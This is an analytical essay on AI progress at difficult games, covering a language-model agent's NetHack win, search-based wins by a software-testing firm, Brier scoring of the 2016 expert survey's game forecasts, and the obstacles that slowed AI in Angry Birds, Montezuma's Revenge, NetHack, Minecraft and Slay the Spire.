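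On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack after 37,140 turns, playing a dwarven Valkyrie named CodexDelver. This was the first recorded win by a language-model agent, as far as Kenny could determine in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026). Astra won on its third attempt, after coming close on its first. It played on Hardfought, a public server, and the filename of the server's own record of the game contains a timestamp from 9 September. Such servers normally use the time at which a game starts, so the winning game probably lasted about twelve days.

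In January, Kenny had been convinced that success would depend on a carefully handcrafted harness. Astra wrote its own. Kenny did not contribute a line of code to it and did not read the code that Astra had written. The harness had four main parts, and each addressed a problem that had held earlier agents back:

- **Observations.** Astra saw the game as text in a terminal, as a human player on the server does, with some extra structure added.
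- **Actions.** It could send a batch of moves at once, with safeguards against carrying on blindly. A batch of twenty steps along a corridor saves nineteen decisions, but it is dangerous if a soldier ant appears after the third. CodeHack's skills stop for the same reason when a monster comes within reach.
- **Helper code.** Programs took care of the tedious parts of play, so the model could spend its effort on decisions that needed thought.
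- **Memory.** Astra kept what it needed to remember in files, and did not have to carry the whole game in one enormous conversation.

The agent could also consult reference material while it played, including the game's source code. The source code gives exact rules that most players only partly remember, such as how long a hero must wait between prayers to pray safely. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus pointed out in 2023 that NetHack's rules are extremely difficult to write down, let alone fit into a language model's context. An agent that can open files doesn't need all the rules in its context, because it can look up the rule for cursed grease when it finds a can of grease.

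Whether Astra's use of the source code counts as cheating depends on the comparison. The source gives the rules that apply in every game, but not the layout of the current dungeon or the next roll of the dice. Human players use it too, and *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes reading it as practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts. The programmers of the 2021 bots could also build in anything they knew about the rules. So Astra had no kind of information that a determined human player couldn't get, though it could consult the source far more quickly and patiently.

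Other conditions were much easier than in 2021. The NetHack Challenge stopped each game after 30 minutes, so a program would have had to play more than 20 turns a second to reach 37,140 turns. AutoAscend could play at roughly that speed, but a language model that stops to think can't. If Astra's game really lasted twelve days, it averaged about one turn every 28 seconds. The competition's other limit, a million steps, probably wouldn't have been a problem.

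Astra's hero was easier too. Entrants in 2021 received a hero at random, while Astra had a Valkyrie, the role many players choose for their first win. The version of the game made less difference, since Astra won version 3.6.7 and the competition had used 3.6.6. Astra's version wasn't the latest, however. NetHack 5.0.0 was out by May 2026, when tux3 (2026) remarked in *DYWYPI?*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, that the game had become a little harder over the years.

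Money would also have been an obstacle in a competition that ran thousands of games per entry. In Cupiał and colleagues' test, GPT-5 cost $6.44 per game with skills, for at most 5,000 steps. At that rate, 37,140 turns would cost roughly $48, or about $374 with keystrokes instead of skills. These are probably underestimates, since many of GPT-5's games must have ended early, and Astra is a different model that may have thought for much longer. Even at $48 a game, the 4,096 games of one final-round submission in 2021 would have cost nearly $200,000, about ten times the competition's total prize money.

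The agent's reliability is also very uncertain after one win in three attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a first win on the third attempt would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 84% for that chance. At the low end, Astra was lucky to win, and its win rate is no better than the average for games on a public server. That is hard to believe, because its first attempt came close to winning. It is also quite possible that the chance of success changed between attempts, because an agent that writes its own harness can improve it after a loss.

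Küttler and colleagues proposed in 2020 calling NetHack solved once an agent ascended ten times in a row with random heroes. An agent that wins a third of its games would do this in about one of every 59,000 sets of ten games. For a 50% chance of ten straight wins, it would need to win about 93% of its games across all roles, including the Tourist.

The division between neural networks and hand-written rules had mostly disappeared by the time Astra won, so its win was not a clear victory for neural networks. Astra is a neural network, but no one trained it on NetHack in the way that the 2021 entrants trained theirs. It won with the help of programs, as AutoAscend did, but it wrote them itself, while people wrote AutoAscend's over several months.

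It is unclear whether Astra would also have won with Kenny's old harness instead of the one it wrote itself, because both the model and the harness changed between January and September. Separating their effects would require running Astra in Glyphbox, or an older model in Astra's harness. The evidence from GPT-5 suggests that a good harness can nearly triple an agent's progression without a better model, but a gain of that size can hardly explain the whole rise from 4.64% to an ascension.

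### Winning by software testing

In November 2026, a software-testing company called Antithesis reported a far higher success rate than anyone before it, using an approach that had little to do with ordinary play. Its tools descend from the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it fail. Will Wilson, one of the founders, recalls that his co-founder suggested building a fuzzer smart enough to beat NetHack before the company existed. The two problems are closely related because a rare bug and a win at NetHack are both states that a program reaches only after a long and unlikely series of inputs.

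Ryan and colleagues report that Antithesis can find a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. When it succeeds, it usually takes less than two minutes. They call it the first system to win quickly and reliably with any kind of hero, and they dismiss earlier wins by bots and GPT-6 Astra as narrow escapes that relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles.

To "find a path", Antithesis starts from a seed and searches for a series of keypresses that wins in the dungeon the seed produces. A path that ends in death wastes only the computing time spent on it, because the search can try another. Astra, by contrast, played one game on a server from beginning to end, and if CodexDelver had died, that dungeon would have been lost for good.

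This depends on *determinism*, meaning that the same keys always have the same result. NetHack rolls dice constantly, but a formula generates the rolls, so a computer that starts from the same seed and receives the same inputs will produce the same rolls. Making a whole computer this predictable is difficult, and Antithesis built a layer of software called a deterministic hypervisor to do it. Wilson considers a simpler form of determinism the bare minimum for beating NetHack. With it, the program can return to any earlier moment by replaying the keys that led there, even without a saved copy.

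A small calculation shows how much this changes the game. Imagine that a win requires surviving 100 dangerous moments and that a fairly good player survives each with a probability of 95%. With a single life, the player wins with probability

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or about once in 170 games. A player who can go back to just before each danger needs about 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05 tries per danger on average, or 105 in all. The second player makes no better decisions than the first but wins almost every time.

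If a hero needs a blow that lands one time in twenty, a player with one life should look for another plan, but a search can go back and try slightly different moves until the blow lands, which takes about twenty tries on average. The 2019 bot SWAGGINZZZ had also exploited the predictability of the game's random numbers, using it to steer a Tourist to one of the fastest wins on record.

Ordinary players on a public server don't know the seed, can't replay the dungeon and can't take back a death, so the comparison with Astra's "lucky" win is rather unfair. Astra got only one try at each dungeon and needed a good deal of skill or luck, or both, while a search that can repeat any moment doesn't need to be lucky on any particular try.

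The speed is still impressive. Wilson writes that capable AI agents using Antithesis's tool can beat NetHack in 30 seconds, whereas a blind search through a game of tens of thousands of turns would take longer than the age of the universe, even with perfect replay. The search therefore needs some guidance about what to look for. People or AI agents describe part of the task, and the search fills in the rest. Software testing customers want exactly this kind of path to a rare state, because it lets an engineer reproduce a bug. But finding a path does not produce a program that can play other games of NetHack. If a single die roll came out differently, the remaining keystrokes would probably no longer win the game.

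The 2018 argument over Go-Explore was about the same ability to return to earlier states. A NetHack equivalent of Go-Explore's second phase would be to train an agent on many thousands of winning paths from different seeds. However, paths that a search found by retrying risky moves until they succeeded might be poor training data, because an agent with one life should not copy a move that works one time in twenty.

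### NetHack at the end of 2026

The results of the past five years come from such different conditions that ranking them by outcome alone would be misleading.

| Player | Hero | Dungeon | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend in the 2021 competition | random | new each game | 30 minutes or a million steps per game | no wins in thousands of games |
| GPT-5 with skills, from Cupiał and colleagues | human Valkyrie | new each game | 5,000 steps per game | average progression of 4.64% |
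| Best agent with a full log, from Fox and colleagues | – | same seed for five games | 20,000 actions per game | 40.8% in its best game |
| GPT-6 Astra, from Kenny | dwarven Valkyrie | new each game | about twelve days for the winning game | won on the third attempt |
| Antithesis, from Ryan and colleagues | any | same seed until a path wins | five minutes of searching | path found on nearly 80% of seeds |

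GPT-6 Astra's win is the only one in the table under the rules that human players accept, with one life in an unknown dungeon.

The obvious next experiment is to have a current model play a few dozen games with random heroes on an ordinary server and count the wins. Thirty games would be enough to distinguish an agent that wins half the time from one that wins one game in ten. If a game takes twelve days, all thirty could be run in parallel in the same twelve days. The difficulty would be roles such as the Tourist and the Healer, which may die before even a good harness can help much.

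## How the 2016 game forecasts scored

The 2016 survey had no question about NetHack, but seven of its 32 tasks involved playing other games. In February 2023, Levermore compared all 32 forecasts with what AI had publicly done by then. He judged that AI had achieved ten of them, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. Progress had been faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

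### The Brier score

Levermore graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the forecaster's probability for event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way. Picking at random among 10%, 50% and 90% would score 0.36 on average.

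Levermore scored only the answers from the fixed-probabilities framing, because the fixed-years answers began with 2026. With his year's allowance for building a program, he looked up each forecast at 5.5 years after the survey instead of 6.5. He then rounded it down to the nearest of the three probabilities on the questionnaire, or up to 10% if it was lower still. For example, respondents gave the Python task a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, so it counted as 10%. His forecasts and verdicts add up as follows:

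| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Judged met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Poker was the only task forecast at 90%, and Levermore judged it met. Three of the seven tasks forecast at 50% were games (Angry Birds, StarCraft II and Atari after 20 minutes of practice), and he judged all three unmet.

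Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, partly because shifting all their dates would have made the score worse. He calculated that it would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. The difference may be smaller, since applying his rounding rule to the published forecasts gives about 0.24 and 0.25. Ten tasks out of 32 is 31%, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that figure in 2016, so the experts deserve credit for judging the overall pace, but the score is little evidence that they knew which tasks would come first.

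Most of the error came from faster-than-expected progress. AI had already met six of the tasks counted as 10% likely, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python code, and these account for 4.86 of the 6.80. The seven game tasks have an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.24 for the other 25. Their error is low despite slow progress on games because the rounding put every game except poker at 50% or less, so each of those games could add at most 0.25 if AI had not met it.

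A finer method is to draw a straight line between the points that respondents gave. Angry Birds then has an 80% chance at 5.5 years, because that date is three-quarters of the way from its 50% date to its 90% date. The seven forecasts add up to 3.3 expected successes, but Levermore counted one. If the forecasts were right and the tasks independent, the chance of at most one success would be about 4%. The chance of at most two would be about 22%, so a second success would have made the result unremarkable. Whether games as a group lagged the survey therefore depends on individual verdicts, several of which are disputable.

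### One miss at 90%

Because the method rounded the Angry Birds forecast down to 50%, the task added 0.25 to the sum. It would have added the same amount if a program had beaten the best players in the world, so the survey's best-known miss did not affect its score.

Half a year later, at the six-year mark, the forecast reached 90%. The error would then have been 0.81, and the average over 32 tasks would have risen by (0.81 − 0.25) / 32, or about 0.018, from 0.21 to 0.23.

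The Angry Birds miss is, by itself, weak evidence about the forecasters' calibration. If forecasters are well calibrated, about one in ten of the things they call 90% likely won't happen. The forecasts gave three tasks a 90% chance of being achieved by dates before the end of 2022: poker, Angry Birds and sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes. Levermore judged that the poker and image tasks had been met. If each of the three really had a 90% chance, there was a 27% chance that at least one would fail.

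Six more tasks, including StarCraft II and Atari after 20 minutes, reached their 90% dates in mid-2026, or will in mid-2027 with the extra year. With nine such forecasts, well-calibrated experts should expect about one miss, and Angry Birds could be that one. If StarCraft II and the Atari task also count as missed, the total is at least three out of nine. Well-calibrated experts would miss that many only about 5% of the time if the tasks were independent, so this would be much better evidence of overconfidence about games than Angry Birds alone.

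### Disputed verdicts

Levermore called his verdicts somewhat subjective and gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks met. He first counted StarCraft II as met. In the comments on a forum copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Alexander objected that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. The task was to beat "the best human players" at least half the time. AlphaStar had done that against professionals, but Levermore decided that the phrase should mean the very best players and changed his verdict.

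Another reader replied that either verdict was reasonable. The task required playing from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar did not do, but a lab could probably have trained a network to read the screen. DeepMind had also limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, because a program that wins by speed alone is boring. Without the limit, it might have beaten anyone. The survey's wording did not mention speed, so the verdict depends on whether respondents assumed such a limit.

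Changing the StarCraft verdict did not affect the Brier score, since the forecast was 50%. The score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 in the same edit because Levermore also changed a second verdict. The experts had given a 10% chance that AI could explain a program's moves in any computer game that machines play well, and he now counted this as met. One of his reasons was that ChatGPT, when asked to imagine watching Agent57 play Montezuma's Revenge, clearly explained what the agent was doing and why.

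Levermore therefore knew about Agent57, which had passed the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games in 2020, so it is surprising that he marked the all-Atari task unmet. Neither the post nor the discussion gives a reason. The short names that reviewers used for the task may have played a part. The survey question was about outperforming "professional game testers". Levermore shortened this to beating "professionals" in his table, and Alexander, who also marked the task unmet, lists it as beating "the best human Atari players". Agent57 would clearly fail Alexander's version, but the experts' forecast was about game testers.

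The word "all" is a better reason for doubt, because there are hundreds of Atari games. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, considered this objection a few days after the Agent57 announcement and still thought the task was more likely than not feasible. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 games at random from 123 that met certain conditions, such as having a single-player mode. If six of the 123 had been too hard for Agent57, a random choice of 50 would have missed all six only about 4% of the time. Grace points out that researchers had spent about eight years developing methods on these particular games, so new ones might be harder. But a lab would have had a year to close the gap.

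Grace's reading fits the survey's wording better than Levermore's verdict does. If Grace is right, the task became feasible before 2021, and the experts had given it a 10% chance of being feasible by then. AI took much longer to beat Montezuma's Revenge, the best-known obstacle on the list, than most Atari games, but beat it sooner than the survey's forecast suggested. Counting the task as met would worsen the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, because the experts had thought it so unlikely. It would also bring the number of game tasks met to two and remove most of the evidence that games lagged as a group.

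Poker could instead change from met to unmet. Alexander counts it as met because Pluribus, a poker program, beat professionals in 2019, including a World Series champion. Commenters on a forum copy of *Atari early* were less sure. One noted that winning the World Series mostly means winning in person at tables of nine or ten, and another wrote that the programs never exploit weak opponents, as any professional would. However, "well enough to win" is a vague standard, because the tournament involves so much luck that even a mediocre player has some chance of winning. Counting poker as unmet would also worsen the score to 0.24.

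### Whether a lab could have done it

The Angry Birds forecast was about what a leading lab could do, but no leading lab appears to have seriously tried. One reader of the forum post thought the task looked achievable and that people had lost interest in the game. Levermore agreed that lack of effort explained most of the miss. He guessed that if top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four tasks: Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes, folding laundry, and Go with human-sized training. He had thought about this for less than 15 minutes and did not put much weight on it.

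*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that the milestone was still unmet but may have been feasible, since no large actor had tried to meet it.

Uncertainty about feasibility does not rescue the forecast completely. Let *q* be the probability that a leading lab could have built a winning program by the 90% date. The expected error of a 90% forecast is then

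$$0.01\,q + 0.81\,(1-q),$$

which is lower than the 0.25 of a 50% forecast only if *q* is above 0.7. Levermore's guess is well below that. If his four tasks were equally likely and independent, a 45% chance of achieving at least two would mean a chance of about 36% for each. Angry Birds may well have been easier than folding laundry, but the programs of the time were so far behind people that 70% seems high. The best description is a probable miss, with some chance that the experts were right and nobody found out.

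A forecast about an actual event avoids this problem. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 70 forecasters answered *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) and put the chance at 60%. The human players won easily, so the forecast's squared error was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The AI had an easier target here than in the survey, because its opponents were mostly conference attendees. Still, the result shows that people were too optimistic about Angry Birds even when the forecast didn't depend on what a large lab might have done.

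### Later surveys

Each later round of the survey included the Angry Birds question again. In 2019, according to Zhang and colleagues, the forecast gave an even chance of AI reaching this milestone by late 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) collected 738 responses to almost the same questions as in 2016. Alexander gives the median date from that round as 2024, again the earliest of the 32 tasks.

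The even-chance date had moved from 2020 to late 2022 and then to 2024, and it was never more than about four years away. Alexander suggests that respondents were mostly expressing how hard a task sounded. If they always answer "a few years" for a task that sounds easy, the date will keep moving later until AI can do the task. The Angry Birds date moved four years later between 2016 and 2022, while the median shift for all the tasks was three years.

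Respondents in 2022 also gave future dates to tasks that AI had already done. They expected poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus, and all Atari games in 2027, seven years after Agent57. They may have assumed that no task on the list had been achieved yet, but Alexander found similar errors on tasks that were still open when the survey closed. ChatGPT met five of them about three months later, when the median forecasts had been four to ten years. The 2024 date for Angry Birds is therefore poor evidence that the task was infeasible in 2022.

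In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and obtained about 250 estimates per task, several times as many as in 2016. They asked again about all 32 tasks, including any they thought AI had already achieved. Respondents expected only a few tasks to take more than ten years, and Angry Birds was not one of them.

### The game forecasts in December 2026

The table updates the verdicts. The forecasts are the 2016 fixed-probabilities medians, interpolated linearly between the given points, with the usual one-year allowance.

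| Task | Forecast chance by now | Levermore's verdict in 2023 | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | over 90% | unmet | unknown, because nobody has published a test of a leading 2026 model |
| Poker | over 90% | met | met, unless the task requires winning the actual tournament |
| StarCraft II | 86% | unmet | no known public win over the very best players from screen video, but possibly feasible since 2019 |
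| Atari in 20 minutes | 86% | unmet | no clear public demonstration |
| Go with human-sized training | 54% | unmet | no clear public demonstration |
| All Atari games | 46% | unmet | probably met since 2020 |
| Random computer game | 46% | unmet | uncertain |

The random-game task is uncertain partly because of NetHack. GPT-6 Astra plays NetHack far better than a human novice, but it could read the game's source code and played for far longer than ten minutes. Also, nobody had picked the game at random.

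It was too early to score the fixed-years answers in 2023, but their first date came in mid-2026. AI Impacts lists a median chance within ten years for each of the seven games, ranging from 10% for Go to 90% for Angry Birds. If only poker and all Atari games count as met, these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than giving each task a 50% chance. The score improves to 0.15 if Angry Birds was also feasible by then, and to 0.10 if both Angry Birds and StarCraft II were. With the extra year, a demonstration of either one by mid-2027 would still count.

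## What the slow games have in common

The experts surveyed in 2016 rated Angry Birds among the easiest of their 32 tasks, so it was not obvious in advance what makes a game slow for AI to master. The table compares the three slow games on six possible obstacles with three games that programs mastered sooner: Go, the strategy game StarCraft II, and Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map.

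| Possible obstacle | Angry Birds | Montezuma's Revenge | NetHack | Go | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fast, accurate simulator | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sparse or misleading rewards | on some levels | yes | yes | no, with self-play | no, with self-play | no, with self-play |
| New levels that defeat memorising | yes | no | yes | no | few maps | no |
| Knowledge that people bring from outside | yes | yes | yes | little | some | some |
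| Little money and effort | yes | no | yes, in 2021 | no | no | no |
| Human test grew harder | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |

Outside knowledge is the only row with a "yes" for all three slow games, but it also depends most on judgement. Length and complexity can't fully explain the slow progress either, because DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat almost all human players at StarCraft II, where a game takes thousands of decisions with most of the map hidden.

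Six games are too few to support firm conclusions. Tests in which researchers removed one obstacle and measured the result are better evidence, although they usually changed something else too.

### Simulators

Angry Birds is the only one of the six games without a fast, accurate simulator. Its developer never published the physics, and the competition server runs in real time. Xue and colleagues partly solved this problem with Phy-Q, whose copy of the game runs up to 50 times faster. The learning agents they trained in it beat the hand-written programs on new tasks built from familiar templates, but did worse than all of them on unfamiliar templates. Phy-Q's tasks also differ from competition levels, because each tests a single kind of physical reasoning and competition levels often need several. Even so, fast practice mostly taught the agents particular arrangements of blocks rather than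 the underlying rules.

A program could also search for its next shots in an exact copy of the game, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. The simulation agent IHSEV tried 106 angles per shot, at about 15 seconds per simulation. Looking two shots ahead would take 106 + 106² = 11,342 simulations. If the copy ran at 50 times normal speed, they would take about an hour on one computer or a minute on 60. A program with an exact copy might therefore have solved the 2017 level that defeated all ten entrants, without reasoning about why hitting the wood works.

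A missing simulator can't explain the slow progress in the other two games, because both run far faster on an ordinary laptop than a person can play. Results in both changed a great deal when programs could restore earlier states, as Go-Explore and Antithesis did, but being able to undo a death makes a game easier.

### Rewards

Two experiments on Montezuma's Revenge suggest that rare rewards caused much of the delay. Burda and colleagues ran the cleanest test, in which a novelty bonus more than tripled their learning algorithm's average score for about the same amount of play. Salimans and Chen got a much larger effect by starting practice close to the next reward, but they also changed more, since their method needed a route found by people, saved games and a version of the game without random disturbances.

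The explanation doesn't fit Angry Birds well, because a program gets feedback within seconds on whether a shot killed a pig. That feedback is misleading only on levels where the right first shot kills no pigs.

NetHack's score goes up often, but an agent can raise it by staying near the surface, without getting closer to winning. RAPH, the best neural entry of 2021, avoided most of this problem by training its network only on fights, where rewards come quickly. Its median score was only about a third of AutoAscend's. Hand-written skills handled everything outside the fights, so the result doesn't show how much the change of reward helped.

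The three contrast games all have two sides, so a program can get regular rewards by playing against itself. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the card game Slay the Spire 2, points out that the best-known programs for Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 all learned through large-scale self-play, which a single-player game does not allow. Angry Birds, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack are all single-player, but so is Breakout, which the deep Q-network played far better than a professional tester by 2015. Having no opponent seems to matter mainly when the game's own rewards are rare or misleading.

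### New levels

AI took years to play Montezuma's Revenge well even though its rooms are the same every time, so progress can be slow in a game without new levels. Memorising eventually helped, since Go-Explore's routes depend on the rooms staying the same.

In the other two games, "new" means different things. NetHack's algorithm builds dungeons by arranging familiar parts in new ways. Küttler and colleagues largely removed the obstacle of unfamiliar arrangements by training agents on more dungeons, but the agents still played poorly.

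The people who design levels for the Angry Birds competition can invent new ideas as well as new arrangements. Phy-Q tests the two separately, and its learning agents lost more than half of their success rate when the template, or underlying idea, was new too. AngryBNU dropped even further, from doing reasonably well on levels it had practised to scoring zero in the 2017 competition. It seems that agents can learn to handle new arrangements with more practice, but new ideas are much harder.

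### What people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on knowledge from outside a game. They built a small game modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made versions that disguised parts of the game but kept the same layout, rewards and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but were not told the goal or what earned a reward.

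| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and fire for the ladder | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
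| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 did, so people used the pictures to work out the goal as well as to avoid danger. But hiding which things were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were, because people explore by going to whatever stands out.

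The last version made people about eleven times slower, and their movements looked almost random. Many gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the people who gave up were the slowest, the 20-minute figure is too low.

Dubey and colleagues also tested whether the disguised games were simply harder to see. They trained a reinforcement-learning program with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the use of platforms made no significant difference to the program. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the practice it needed, probably because its type of network treats similar patches of the screen alike. The averages cover only successful runs, but the contrast with people is clear.

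But outside knowledge explains only part of the gap. In an early version of the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the program needed about four million either way. If the full disguise had made people eleven times slower here too, they would have needed about 33,000, and the program would still have needed about 120 times as many.

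Some of what remains is players' knowledge that things fall, that the left arrow key moves left and that games have goals, none of which the disguise hid. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled, and found it extremely hard to finish themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Outside knowledge can also hurt. In another small game, 30 people assumed a princess was the goal, walked straight to her and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

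Researchers have run the opposite experiment by giving knowledge to programs. Go-Explore's score on Montezuma's Revenge rose about fifteenfold when people specified which facts about the screen mattered. In NetHack, a library of hand-written skills more than doubled GPT-5's average progression, mostly by helping it carry out its plans. The evidence for Angry Birds is less direct. Hand-written programs did best on the Phy-Q tasks for which their programmers had written a suitable rule.

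### Money and effort

There is no common measure of effort across these games, but some figures exist.

| Player | Builders | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | DeepMind | over 30 million games against itself |
| Agent57 | DeepMind | up to 78 billion frames per Atari game |
| Salimans and Chen's agent for Montezuma's Revenge | OpenAI | two weeks on 128 graphics processors |
| Kakao Brain's NetHack agents | a company's research team | 10 billion steps each |
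| AutoAscend, for NetHack | two programmers | none |
| DQ-Birds, for Angry Birds | two researchers | about 115,000 screenshots |

DQ-Birds had by far the least practice of the learning programs. Each of Kakao Brain's agents took about 87,000 steps for every screenshot DQ-Birds had. According to Wolter and colleagues, much of the work on BamBirds came from student projects and theses. Other teams with learning programs did worse than DQ-Birds and stopped competing.

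Those departures make it hard to tell whether a lack of effort caused the slow progress. A game may stay unsolved because few people work on it, but people may also leave because their methods aren't working. Nobody has tested this by putting a large lab's resources into Angry Birds, so it's still uncertain whether the milestone was "feasible" in the survey's sense.

A lack of effort does not explain the slow progress on Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind, OpenAI and Uber all worked on it, yet five years passed between the first deep Q-network and the programs that beat the human baseline. In NetHack, a neural agent came nowhere near winning after 10 billion steps of practice. When GPT-6 Astra won, Kenny had written none of the harness, so little effort had gone into NetHack itself, and the money had been spent on a general model.

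### The human standard

The Angry Birds test became harder. An agent that shoots at random pigs solved nearly half of the levels from earlier competitions, while a similar agent solved none of the 2021 levels. The first agent could retry levels, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The organisers also deliberately made the 2017 contest against people harder.

Harder competition levels can't explain the whole lag, though, because BamBirds also performed far worse than the average person on Phy-Q's tasks, each of which is built around a single physical rule.

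BotHack farmed black puddings in NetHack in 2015, but a rule change prevented the bots of 2021 from doing the same. Those bots were also different programs from BotHack, so their failure doesn't show how much harder the rule change made the game.

For Montezuma's Revenge, the choice of standard made no difference in the early years, because the deep Q-network scored zero. The choice matters for later programs such as Agent57, which beat the human baseline but scored far below the world record.

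### Minecraft

Minecraft is a game about digging and building in a world of blocks, and players usually count killing the Ender Dragon as finishing it. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave this goal to four copies of a Google coding agent. They supplied no strategy and let the agents divide the work themselves. Each agent controlled its character by writing short JavaScript programs, running them and reading the text output. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having run 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

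The agents faced several of the proposed obstacles at once. They had no simulator to practice in, the world was new to them, and their only stated goal took thirteen interdependent steps to reach. None of this stopped them, which suggests that these obstacles matter much less to an agent that already knows about the game.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, and the agents used this knowledge during the run. They needed pearls from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport towards anyone who looks at them. Three agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and attacked from inside. Another agent looked for the dragon's portal using magical eyes that fly towards it. The agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. Its estimate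 was 43 metres from the portal, after a journey of 1.3 kilometres.

Knowing about a game did not always mean using that knowledge in time. Crystals on top of tall pillars keep healing the dragon, and destroying them is standard advice for human players. The team took about 21 hours to act on this advice, and had already been fighting the dragon for hours by then.

The conditions were also favorable. The game ran on Easy difficulty, and the software gave the agents an exact list of nearby blocks and creatures, even those behind solid rock, and planned their routes. The team lost a character every 2.7 minutes on average, but each came back to life, whereas the first death in NetHack would have ended the game. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, so the agents' reliability is unknown.

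Once a capable general model exists, the extra effort for one game can be small. The model calls made before the win cost about $520 at the introductory price. Two community projects had killed the dragon shortly before. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent, playing on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other played a fixed world in which monsters do not attack.

A version of Minecraft with renamed blocks and different recipes would test the role of outside knowledge more directly. A model could no longer rely on what it had read about the game, much as the players in Dubey and colleagues' study could no longer rely on the picture of a key.

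### Slay the Spire

In the card game Slay the Spire, a single player fights through three acts and adds cards to a small starting deck. The map, the enemies and the cards on offer change each time, and death ends the run. Ou and Chen (2026) tested general models on the game for Epoch AI, a research organisation, in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*. The models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, whereas only months earlier the best models could barely win.

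Whether the game counts as slow therefore depends heavily on the test. Players of all abilities upload their runs of the sequel to a public site, and they win 11–20% of those at the hardest standard setting, depending on the character. A model that won 20% there would match the typical uploader. Chen and colleagues cite win rates of up to 35% for the best general models on the sequel.

*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), by Chen and Xie, measures the effect of a harder test on trained programs whose policies stayed the same. Between the second-hardest setting and the hardest, which adds a second final boss, the win rate fell from 39.3% to 15.6% for one character and from 30.1% to 12.5% for another.

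Comparing the same work with AlphaDefect, Chen and colleagues' program, is a good test of whether an accurate simulator is enough. Both teams trained their programs in the game's own code and let them restart practice from positions they had already reached. The amount of practice was similar for most characters. Averaged over the same five characters, Chen and Xie's programs won 8% of games at the hardest setting, while AlphaDefect won about 71%. The teams used different versions of the game and differed in many details of training, so no single change explains the gap. But an accurate simulator and a billion decisions of practice were not enough on their own.

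AlphaDefect's skill transferred to the released game because its simulator was accurate. It won 645 of 866 runs, almost exactly the 642.5 expected from its results in the simulator. MYTBirds trained in a clone of Angry Birds with slightly different physics, which may have kept its skill from transferring in 2018.

The game rewards only a win, which comes after about 800 decisions with one typical character. Chen and colleagues added small rewards for each floor climbed and larger ones for each boss. They did not measure how the program would have done without these additions, so it shows only that sparse rewards in a game need not prevent success.

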